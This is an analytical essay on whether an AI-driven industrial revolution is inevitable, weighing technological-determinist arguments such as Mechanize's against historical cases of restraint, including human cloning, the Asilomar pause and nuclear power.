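# Is an industrial revolution driven by strong AI inevitable?

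## What the question asks

An AI-driven industrial revolution is a hypothetical lasting rise in economic growth, to several times its present rate, that would follow once artificial intelligence (AI) could do nearly all the work people are now paid to do. It is named after the Industrial Revolution that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, when coal, steam and machinery raised output beyond what farming societies could achieve. Economists, historians, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether a change on that scale will happen again, and those who expect it disagree about whether anyone could prevent it.

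Much of the disagreement is about what "AI", "revolution" and "inevitable" mean. Each word has a strict sense and a loose one, and people often defend a claim in the loose sense and then draw conclusions from the strict one.

### Terms and thresholds

Strong AI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, so that it can replace human labour and not only assist it. Weak AI does particular tasks or assists people, who still do the rest of the work. Both definitions depend only on what work the AI can do, so a machine that understood nothing but could run a hospital, lay bricks and draft contracts would be strong AI. Philosophers use the term differently, following John Searle, who introduced it in 1980 as a name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind.

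The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is vaguer. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term to mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He adds that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. A system could therefore meet his definition of AGI and still fall well short of strong AI.

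Other writers define the technology by its results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It found that most people misunderstood the phrase, partly because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found definitions of "transformative" that range from a modest reorganisation of industries to a change comparable to those historical revolutions. AI has already begun the modest reorganisation, so under that definition there is no need to argue about whether the revolution is inevitable.

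More subtly, the demanding definition can assume the answer. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that the term refers to effects on the world, while AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do. If the effect is part of the definition, "transformative AI will transform the economy" is true whatever happens, and it no longer addresses whether very capable machines produce very fast growth. The argument therefore needs separate terms for the capability, strong AI, and its proposed effect, an industrial revolution.

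The world economy grows by about 3% a year. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, a little over 7 at 10%, and under 3 at 30%, the usual threshold among writers on "explosive" growth. Over 25 years, 3% growth roughly doubles output, while 30% growth multiplies it about 700 times. A lasting rise to 10% would count as a revolution because it is already several times the present rate, whereas a rise to 4% would be economically important but too small to count.

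### Three links

The claim that an industrial revolution driven by strong AI is inevitable combines three claims: people can build strong AI, someone will build it, and it will transform the economy once it exists. Each can be false even if the ones before it are true. Strong AI might be possible but never built because governments forbid it or investors lose patience. It might also be built but have little effect on growth, either because of a bottleneck (a task or input that limits total output however much the others improve) or because the law keeps AI out of most jobs.

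The claim holds only if strong AI is possible, somebody builds it, and it transforms the economy. Suppose someone gives each of these conditions a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all three is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, which is a strong expectation but far from inevitability. Being 90% sure of the whole claim would require about 96.5% confidence in each condition, and being 99% sure would require about 99.7%.

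Each probability in this calculation has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because the steps are not independent. If strong AI turned out to be easy to build, more people would be able to build it, and preventing them all would be harder. Multiplying three separate guesses without accounting for this will usually give too low a number. Splitting almost any forecast into enough steps can also make it look unlikely. The 73% is an illustration of how confidence falls with each added step, not an estimate.

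### What "inevitable" can mean

An outcome is inevitable if it is certain or nearly certain across the realistic courses history could take, whatever particular people choose. It is contingent if it depends on choices, institutions or accidents that could go otherwise. A contingent outcome can still be very likely, as when a large majority in parliament supports a bill but could still vote it down. Similarly, strong AI might be 95% likely because a handful of companies and governments are set on building it, and still be contingent because they could choose not to. People who go from "likely" to "inevitable" usually rely on some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

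"Inevitable" could mean that the revolution will happen eventually, that it will happen about when people expect it, or that it will take one particular form, with particular owners, uses and winners. Someone can be more confident of one of these claims than of another. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published the first statement that a technological "singularity" (runaway progress beyond human understanding) was inevitable. Fisher and Severini recount that he was surer that it would come than of how, and that he thought the technical route both unpredictable and unimportant.

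The case that strong AI will eventually drive an industrial revolution can be simple. If a technology is possible and very valuable, somebody needs to build it only once, in any country and any century, whereas preventing it requires everyone to refrain forever. This argument reveals almost nothing about the date, which a war, a treaty or a dead end in research could move by decades. It also doesn't settle whether a few firms or the public will own the machines, or whether they will displace workers within five years or fifty. A claim that the revolution will happen by a certain date or in a certain form can't be more probable than the claim that it will happen at all, and is usually much less probable. But most people care about the date and form, since a revolution that arrives in 2090 would make little difference to a worker who is forty now.

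Predicted dates have a poor record. The American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasters now revise their dates within months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as writing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, "will be happening in 2027 after all". People can believe that something is close and still think it could be stopped. The same article reports that even in Kokotajlo's circle, most people think the extreme dangers are a few years off but not inevitable.

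### Four positions and two camps

Four positions recur in the debate. One is that strong AI is bound to come, because rivals who stand to gain will build whatever is possible. On this view, a company or state that abstains lets another take the lead and at most delays strong AI.

Opponents reply that societies can refuse strong AI, as they have refused or restricted other technologies. Building it takes money, chips, electricity and skilled people, and governments have some control over all of these.

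Some take a more economic view and expect weak AI to change the economy only gradually. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, uses the examples of steam and electricity to argue that such technologies have their full effects only after a broad reorganisation of the economy.

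Finally, some people think weak AI could take strong AI's place. If specialised systems under human direction supplied most of what people want from AI, there would be less reason to build a machine that also replaces the people directing them.

Fisher and Severini, both of Georgetown University, divide the field into two broader camps, "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists, including Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is certain. Kurzweil bases this on a law of accelerating returns that he traces back to the Big Bang, and he expects the change in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, made his forecast conditional on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence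 being feasible, and considered both likely but not guaranteed. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but predict less change. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting; one of them, the economist Daron Acemoglu, limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

They mainly argue that the camps disagree more about history than about machines. They think science can't settle any of the three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovations will outrun bottlenecks, keep level with them or fall behind. The best evidence for this is Kurzweil's long dispute with the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Where Kurzweil saw exponential growth, Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which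 rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil answered that they differed only over how long the flattening would take. Measuring present-day computers could not have settled the dispute. Modis's curves were no more reliable, though. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Bostrom relied on surveys of experts for his dates. Fisher and Severini object that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves ran, which probably favoured people who already took AGI seriously.

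The typology has no place for someone who thinks that strong AI is possible and would transform the economy, but that governments can and should forbid it. This person is neither a skeptic about the technology nor a believer in its inevitability. Fisher and Severini come close to this view at the end of their paper, where they argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it, which would make its inevitability contingent on people's beliefs.

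They also wrote in January 2025, and some of the disagreement has since become easier to test. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five signs that AI has broken with the ordinary pattern of technical change:

- simple scaling models stop predicting how well systems perform;
- systems materially improve their own training without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and other controls can contain it;
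- computing power, energy and data cease to be limits;
- change overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, where earlier technologies gave them years.

One can look for these things, but he sets no numbers for most of them, so two observers could score the same year differently.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The strongest AI systems of November 2026 can do long stretches of computer work unaided but are unreliable at much ordinary office work. Anthropic says its model Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced, from an empty folder, an operating system that boots on a laptop. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports this claim along with a score of 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. It also reports that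 no model scored above 53.9% on a test of business workflows. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by his computer-only standard. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (after his own adjustment), about a fortieth and a thirtieth of what benchmark trends imply. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and slower where the work calls for judgment. When the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated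 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These are all still weak AI, since people choose the tasks, check the results and do the remaining work. Their rapid improvement is evidence that strong AI can be built, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect growth. Test scores measure how well a model does the tasks it is given, while economic output also depends on tasks that people haven't handed over to AI, many of them physical. Kishtainy cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus which suggest that most of the conditions for an economic singularity are far from being met. But Nordhaus could only examine an economy in which people do most of the work, so his findings are what we would expect whether or not growth takes off once machines replace labour.

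## The case that strong AI is bound to be built

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most uncompromising recent case that strong AI will come whatever anyone decides. It argues that people have no real choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. Mechanize, which published the essay and was founded by the three, sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models, and its declared aim is to automate the whole economy. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The founders stand to gain if recruits and investors believe the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

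Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and people usually invent it soon after its prerequisites are in place.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. If it offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can match, a ban only delays it.
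4. AI that replaces workers offers such advantages, because its output doesn't depend on how many people are available to use it.
5. Therefore someone will build AI that can do virtually every human job, and any nation that abstains will fall far behind.

Premises 1 and 2 are generalisations about history, and both could be true of a technology that nobody wants. Premises 3 and 4 matter more to the argument. If people can build a machine that gives its owners an overwhelming advantage, it matters little whether inventors usually work in parallel or whether the Aztecs laid out their streets in grids. But the argument also needs strong AI to be buildable, and on this Barnett and colleagues say only that a machine could in principle perform any task. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether anyone can find out how to build such machines, or at what cost.

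### Completion and competition

Philosophers and historians had made versions of this argument long before. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It predicts that people will find some way to fly or to store information, but not that they will build aeroplanes or hard disks, and it gives no date. Bostrom accepted that the conjecture could be false, for example if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people worked on it.

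The conjecture applies only if technological development continues. A nuclear war, or a lasting world government hostile to research, could end development altogether, and then the conjecture would not apply. A ban on strong AI alone would not end development, because medicine, chip-making and ordinary software would carry on. The conjecture therefore implies that someone would eventually build strong AI despite the ban. Opponents of inevitability dispute this, because they think a society might keep inventing everything else without building strong AI. To answer them, a defender of the conjecture needs to identify a mechanism that keeps pushing people back towards the banned technology.

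In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner thought that technology followed a nearly fixed sequence, since each advance requires knowledge and engineering skill that only earlier advances provide. As evidence he cited simultaneous inventions, the rarity of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and the apparent predictability of technology's general direction. However, he thought technological determinism belonged mainly to one period, when markets drove technical change and governments had only rudimentary means of guiding it. He thought better means of guidance would weaken technology's influence on society.

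In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general mechanism, similar to natural selection, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions, some of which make them richer or stronger in war. Stronger societies conquer, outproduce or frighten their rivals, who then disappear or copy them. Eventually, only the technologies and institutions that help societies compete remain, even if nobody wanted that result.

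Dafoe argued that this holds at some scales and not at others. A study of one laboratory over ten years will find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, while a study of many rival states over several centuries will find that competition weeds out choices that weaken a state. Historians who stress choice and those who stress technology's own momentum can therefore both be right. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and did without industrial machinery for two centuries, which did little harm while foreign powers stayed away. American warships arrived in 1853, and about fifty years later Japan's modern navy defeated Russia's.

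Some statistical evidence also supports the mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined how nearly 160 countries took up twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over the past two centuries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Milner and Solstad explain this by arguing that new technology hurts established industries, which lobby against it, and that leaders overrule the lobbies when they fear foreign rivals. They cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

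These results are better evidence of how fast strong AI would spread than of whether anyone would build it, because most countries adopt technologies that someone else has already invented. They also imply that the pressure to adopt depends on circumstances. If competition drives adoption harder in some periods than in others, states would face less pressure in a world dominated by one of them than in a world of several rivals.

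Dafoe's mechanism is also limited because competition harms a society that abstains only if its rivals go ahead. If all the main rivals abstain together, nobody is left to overtake them. The mechanism is therefore good evidence that one country acting alone could not refuse strong AI for ever, but much weaker evidence that the leading countries could not refuse it jointly.

How far a country falls behind by abstaining depends on how much strong AI adds to growth. If an abstaining country grows at 3% a year and the adopters grow at 4%, its economy takes about 72 years to fall to half its original size relative to theirs. If the adopters grow at 10%, it takes about 11 years, and at 30% about three. Barnett and colleagues' claim that abstainers will quickly fall far behind therefore depends on strong AI transforming growth, which they call only likely. A government that expected a modest gain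 could refuse strong AI for decades without falling far behind.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. In the spring of 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost the same telephone.

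In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in a paper titled "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Robert Merton later made a stronger claim, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that multiples are the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Merton thought that many single discoveries would have been multiples if the other researchers had not dropped their work when they learned that someone had beaten them to it.

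Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, draws on a larger collection of 1,546 cases, which the psychologist Dean Simonton compiled from several lists. Kelly reasons that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable, and the honour should fall almost at random. He takes Simonton's data to confirm this. But one would also expect a random pattern if each discovery depended on luck.

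Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made this point in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching up at random into a tree that holds 1,000 apples. Some apples get no hand, some get one and some get several. The apples stand for ripe discoveries, those whose prerequisites are in place, and the hands stand for independent successes. If the average number of successes per discovery is *λ*, the share of discoveries with exactly *k* successes follows the Poisson distribution:

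*P*(*k*) = *λ*^*k* × *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!

If each ripe discovery is made once on average, about 37% are never made, 37% are made once, and 26% are made more than once. A historian who saw only the discoveries that were made would find that about 42% of them were multiples, and might conclude that discovery was close to automatic, even though more than a third of the ripe discoveries had been missed.

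Price's model fits the available records. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Price's 1,000 apples would produce about 184, 61 and 15. But nobody can check how many discoveries never happened, which is the most important number, because they leave no record. A catalogue of multiples can therefore show that a discovery didn't depend on one particular genius, but not that it had to happen.

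But the model doesn't support the case against inevitability either, once we allow for time. The share of discoveries that everyone misses is *e*^(−*λ*), and *λ* rises as people go on trying. Tripling the original effort cuts the share from 37% to 5%, and quintupling it cuts the share to 0.7%. Price's arithmetic shows that we can't infer necessity from multiples, but it also makes Bostrom's conjecture look reasonable, provided that the effort continues and the attempts are independent.

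Attempts to build strong AI are probably not independent. The leading companies train similar networks on similar data, using similar chips. If their shared method has a limit, they will all reach it, and ten companies will be little more likely to succeed than one. A treaty that bound all of them would have a similar effect.

Premise 1 also requires inventions to appear soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for it had become available by their estimate. But their example of the telescope works against them. They observe that nobody could have invented it before learning to grind lenses. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by the late thirteenth century, yet the first clear record of a telescope dates from 1608, when at least two Dutchmen applied for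 patents within weeks of each other. More than one person invented the telescope at about the same time, but they did so about three centuries after people could grind lenses. A defender of the premise could add clearer glass or stronger lenses to the list of prerequisites, perhaps correctly. But no invention could ever count as late if people complete the list only after seeing when it appeared.

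The links between technologies are also less orderly than the idea of prerequisites suggests. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to chart all major inventions and their connections. The chart links the movie camera to the revolver, which dates from the 1500s. The connection is real, but an inventor who had never seen a revolver could presumably have found another way to take pictures in quick succession. Many links on such a chart show how people reached an invention, but other routes may have led there too.

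### Societies that went separate ways

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies still had in common, including irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, hereditary nobles and tax officials. They conclude that societies have little freedom in how they develop, because they must use what works.

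Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same two societies. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to serve individual users, so his product also depends on the outcome. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations invented. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. He rejects it because people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. He dismisses it a little too quickly, since a handcart may be little better than a porter on steep ground. But even if geography is the whole explanation, the example still counts against premise 2, because it shows that people can know a principle and leave its most valuable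 use undeveloped for centuries.

Drago also cites a geared device for tracking the heavens that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. He adds that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia, and that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own. A determinist can reply that people did eventually build complex clockwork, analyse Roman concrete and live under states. Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, since one can always ask for more time. He is right that no finite delay can prove that something won't eventually happen, but for the same reason his cases can't settle the matter in his favour.

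In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives further examples of divergence among premodern societies. Cahokia built a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific navigators used charts made of sticks. The cities of the Indus Valley had a script, trade and monuments, but were much more egalitarian than the early states of the same period. Maas is mainly concerned with people who dismiss such cases by saying they were not true technological civilisations.

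Maas considers several criteria for deciding which societies count as evidence. If a civilisation is defined as a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to claim that all civilisations developed them. A test based on lasting works of art favours people who built in stone. In the second century CE, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but these repeatedly burned down after lightning strikes. A test based on human welfare would exclude inventive tyrannies. Resilience is no better as a test, since stateless peoples sometimes outlasted neighbouring empires or helped to bring them down. The last criterion is whether a society contributed to the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree so much about its causes that it is hard to say which earlier technologies contributed. Maas concludes that people should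 admit evidence from all these societies, whether it points to convergence or divergence, and only then decide how much weight each case deserves.

The charge of circularity is fair and weakens the Aztec comparison, because Barnett and colleagues chose a society that resembled Spain in the features they then listed. A sample that included Cahokia and the Indus cities would look less uniform.

In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner gave a better reason for discounting the premodern past. Under capitalism an "economic force field" guides how people use technology, and without it technical change looks more accidental. Maas replies that agrarian societies were far from static and differed from modern ones only in degree. But that difference in degree may matter. A firm whose rivals find a cheaper method must copy it or go out of business, and the builders of Cahokia faced no comparable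 pressure. The premodern cases are therefore strong evidence against the idea that each problem has one efficient solution, but only weak evidence against Dafoe's claim that competition forces rivals to match each other.

Many of these societies also differed more in their means than in their ends. For example, stick charts and magnetic compasses both help sailors reach land. Such cases don't contradict Bostrom's conjecture, which is only about capabilities. Barnett and colleagues go further and predict roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way. The word "roughly" makes that prediction hard to test, but these cases count against it if it is read at all strictly.

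The same invention also does not always have the same effect. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for Europe's short alphabets. Two societies could both build strong AI and see very different effects on their economies.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what would happen if human history ran again from soon after our species evolved. He first makes the case that it would turn out very differently. New technologies combine old ones, and just 40 components can form about a trillion different sets. Inventors explore only a few of these, rather haphazardly, and designs that get an early lead tend to keep it.

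He then gives reasons to expect some convergence. The useful combinations may be few, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that people can influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms probably turn up sooner or later. Machines that learn look like a major paradigm, though whether they replace people or work under human direction might be one of the details.

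### Do bans only delay?

Barnett and colleagues support premise 3 with a list of failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues discount the apparent successes. They argue that nuclear power had substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation without it is weak evidence that restrictions can last.

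Drago replies that no outcome could count against this argument, because a technology that arrives despite a ban must have offered a decisive advantage, and one that stays unbuilt must not have. The objection isn't fatal, because people can often estimate an advantage before they know the outcome. Anyone could have worked out, before the first government banned cloning, that a clone would take about twenty years to grow up. The difficulty with the list is that Barnett and colleagues selected its examples without counting how many controls failed and how many held. Some did hold. China kept the secret of silk-making from the West for centuries, even though anyone who obtained it could have made a fortune.

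Drago's stronger point is that people can develop substitutes, whereas Premise 3 treats their presence or absence as a fact that governments must accept. Solar and wind power were poor substitutes for coal, and could not compete on price, until governments and investors paid to develop them. People can therefore make a restriction easy to keep by developing a substitute first. Drago hopes to do this for AI by building tools that assist people and are good enough to compete with full automation. His example also shows that this can take a long time, since coal had powered industry for some two centuries before renewable energy became a serious rival.

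Even if every ban is fragile, some bans may never fail. Suppose a worldwide ban on strong AI has a 2% chance of breaking down in its first year. If the chance stays at 2% every year, the probability that the ban lasts a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero. People who claim that bans only delay strong AI have this situation in mind. The result is quite different if the yearly chance declines, as the following figures show.

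| Yearly chance of breakdown, starting at 2% | Ban lasts 50 years | Ban lasts 100 years | Ban lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 years | 7% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 36% | 13% | 0 |
| Halves every 20 years | 61% | 56% | 55% |

In the last row, the yearly chances of failure shrink so fast that they add up to only about 0.59, however many years one includes. The ban's probability of lasting forever is therefore roughly *e*^(−0.59), or 55%. This works only if the chances fall fast enough. If the chance were 2% in the first year, half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the ban would certainly fail eventually, though possibly after a very long time.

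The starting figure of 2% is invented, but the comparison shows that people who think bans only delay strong AI need a reason to believe the risk of a breakdown won't fade. Barnett and colleagues could point to falling costs. If computing power keeps getting cheaper and researchers find more efficient ways to train models, more groups will be able to build strong AI in secret each year, and the first row of the table will be the most realistic. But the risk may also fall over time as inspectors gain experience, compliance becomes a habit, and a generation grows up for whom the ban is normal.

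Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a related objection soon after the essay appeared. He thinks that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's inability to act together as permanent. He concedes that humanity is not well coordinated now, but he sees a long-run trend towards more deliberate collective action, and he wants people to speed it up by building technology that helps groups to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on whether coordination improves enough before labour is automated. In the table above, this would mean that people become able to move the world from the upper rows to the bottom one, as Kulveit expects. His reply is weak on timing, because international institutions have developed over centuries and he offers little evidence that they could improve enough in the few decades that many forecasters expect before strong AI.

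The claim that a ban would "only delay" strong AI also needs some defence, because the delay could be long and useful. If a ban has a constant 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average. In that time researchers could learn how to make strong AI safer, and governments could decide who should own it and how people without jobs would live. Barnett and colleagues clearly think the date matters, since they want strong AI sooner in the hope of medical cures that would extend billions of lives. If getting it some years earlier could do that much good, a delay could also make a great difference, for better or worse.

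Drago asks why a company would need to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. He compares the company's founders with Marx, who declared that revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. The founders can consistently answer that full automation is inevitable but its date isn't fixed, so an engineer who joins them can bring it forward. That answer weakens part of their case, though, because an engineer who hastens full automation is partly responsible for when it happens and how ready people are, even if someone else would have built it later.

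## The case that societies can refuse a technology

People who think societies can refuse strong AI argue mainly from precedent. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists about twenty cases of technological restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas claims that states have held back more often than one would predict from their interests, and more often than people at the time expected, but he doesn't claim that restraint would be easy with AI.

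*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues more broadly that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace infers that people make real choices about technology. The vaccine ban supports her claim better than the delay with penicillin, because people neglected penicillin rather than refused it. Once the Second World War gave governments a pressing need for the drug, factories were mass-producing it within about five years, as a determinist would expect.

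In his newsletter Obsolete, introducing his 2025 Guardian essay on the subject, the journalist Garrison Lovely asks why anyone should build a technology that might kill everyone. He thinks the most common answer is that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if one company holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead. Lovely replies that people deliberately choose which technologies to create, and that they have shaped the forces behind those choices before.

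The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, has looked for evidence in particular cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates the value at stake in the three cases it has investigated. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Countries that hold back nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. By forgoing them during the covid pandemic, the world lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between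 100,000 and a million lives.

These figures are very uncertain. Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published by AI Impacts, draws lessons from the same three cases but estimates the loss from forgoing the trials only as "many thousands of lives" and "billions or trillions of dollars".

### Refusals by scientists

Human cloning is the case in which people most confidently predicted that restraint would fail. In 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton then barred federal money for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* found that contributors to the magazine *WIRED* repeatedly predicted between 1997 and 2002 that someone would clone a human anyway. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If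 I don't do it, someone else will." In 2001 the president of a company with a claim to one of the patents said that someone was surely doing it already, because it was "too bloody easy". Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

Karpf argues that the secret laboratory in these forecasts was never realistic. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. A university team that tried the same with humans would have had to deceive its ethics board and falsify its annual reviews, and every member would have risked their career. Congress never passed a law against human cloning, so in the United States the main restraints were funding rules, ethics boards and fear of disgrace. But Karpf also thinks the case for cloning people was never compelling, so scientists gave up very little by not pursuing it.

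Karpf adds that private investors rarely pay for basic research, so a field that loses public money has few other sources of funding. Governments have much less power over AI through funding, because private companies pay for most of the leading work.

Grace finds it more telling that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, which she thinks would make them more competitive. They have held back without any explicit agreement. A researcher in China broke this norm by editing the genes of babies, but the authorities imprisoned him and his experiment didn't start a race.

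Molecular biologists paused their own work in 1974. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. A group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, all of them did. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that prohibited some experiments and allowed others with precautions.

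In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe credits Asilomar with letting the field advance more safely. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and American authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as the danger seemed smaller. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria. The biologists showed that a small profession can pause a valuable technology, but they always meant to resume the work.

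### Refusals by governments and voters

Nuclear power is a better test, because countries gave up something of obvious value for decades. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, reports that the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, and that no plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. The United States never banned reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety requirements, which according to Korzekwa made plants ten times as expensive to build. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants.

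Korzekwa argues that the slowdown then reinforced itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, tenfold growth would roughly halve costs, and an industry that stopped building would miss that saving. Heninger adds that even countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. An experimental 2-megawatt reactor in China, for example, is based on a 7-megawatt one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. If Heninger is right, a few leading countries slowed nuclear power everywhere without a treaty.

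Regulation was only part of the cause, though. American demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates hurt any project that took ten years to build. The world as a whole also never refused nuclear power. France went ahead with it and came to get most of its electricity from reactors.

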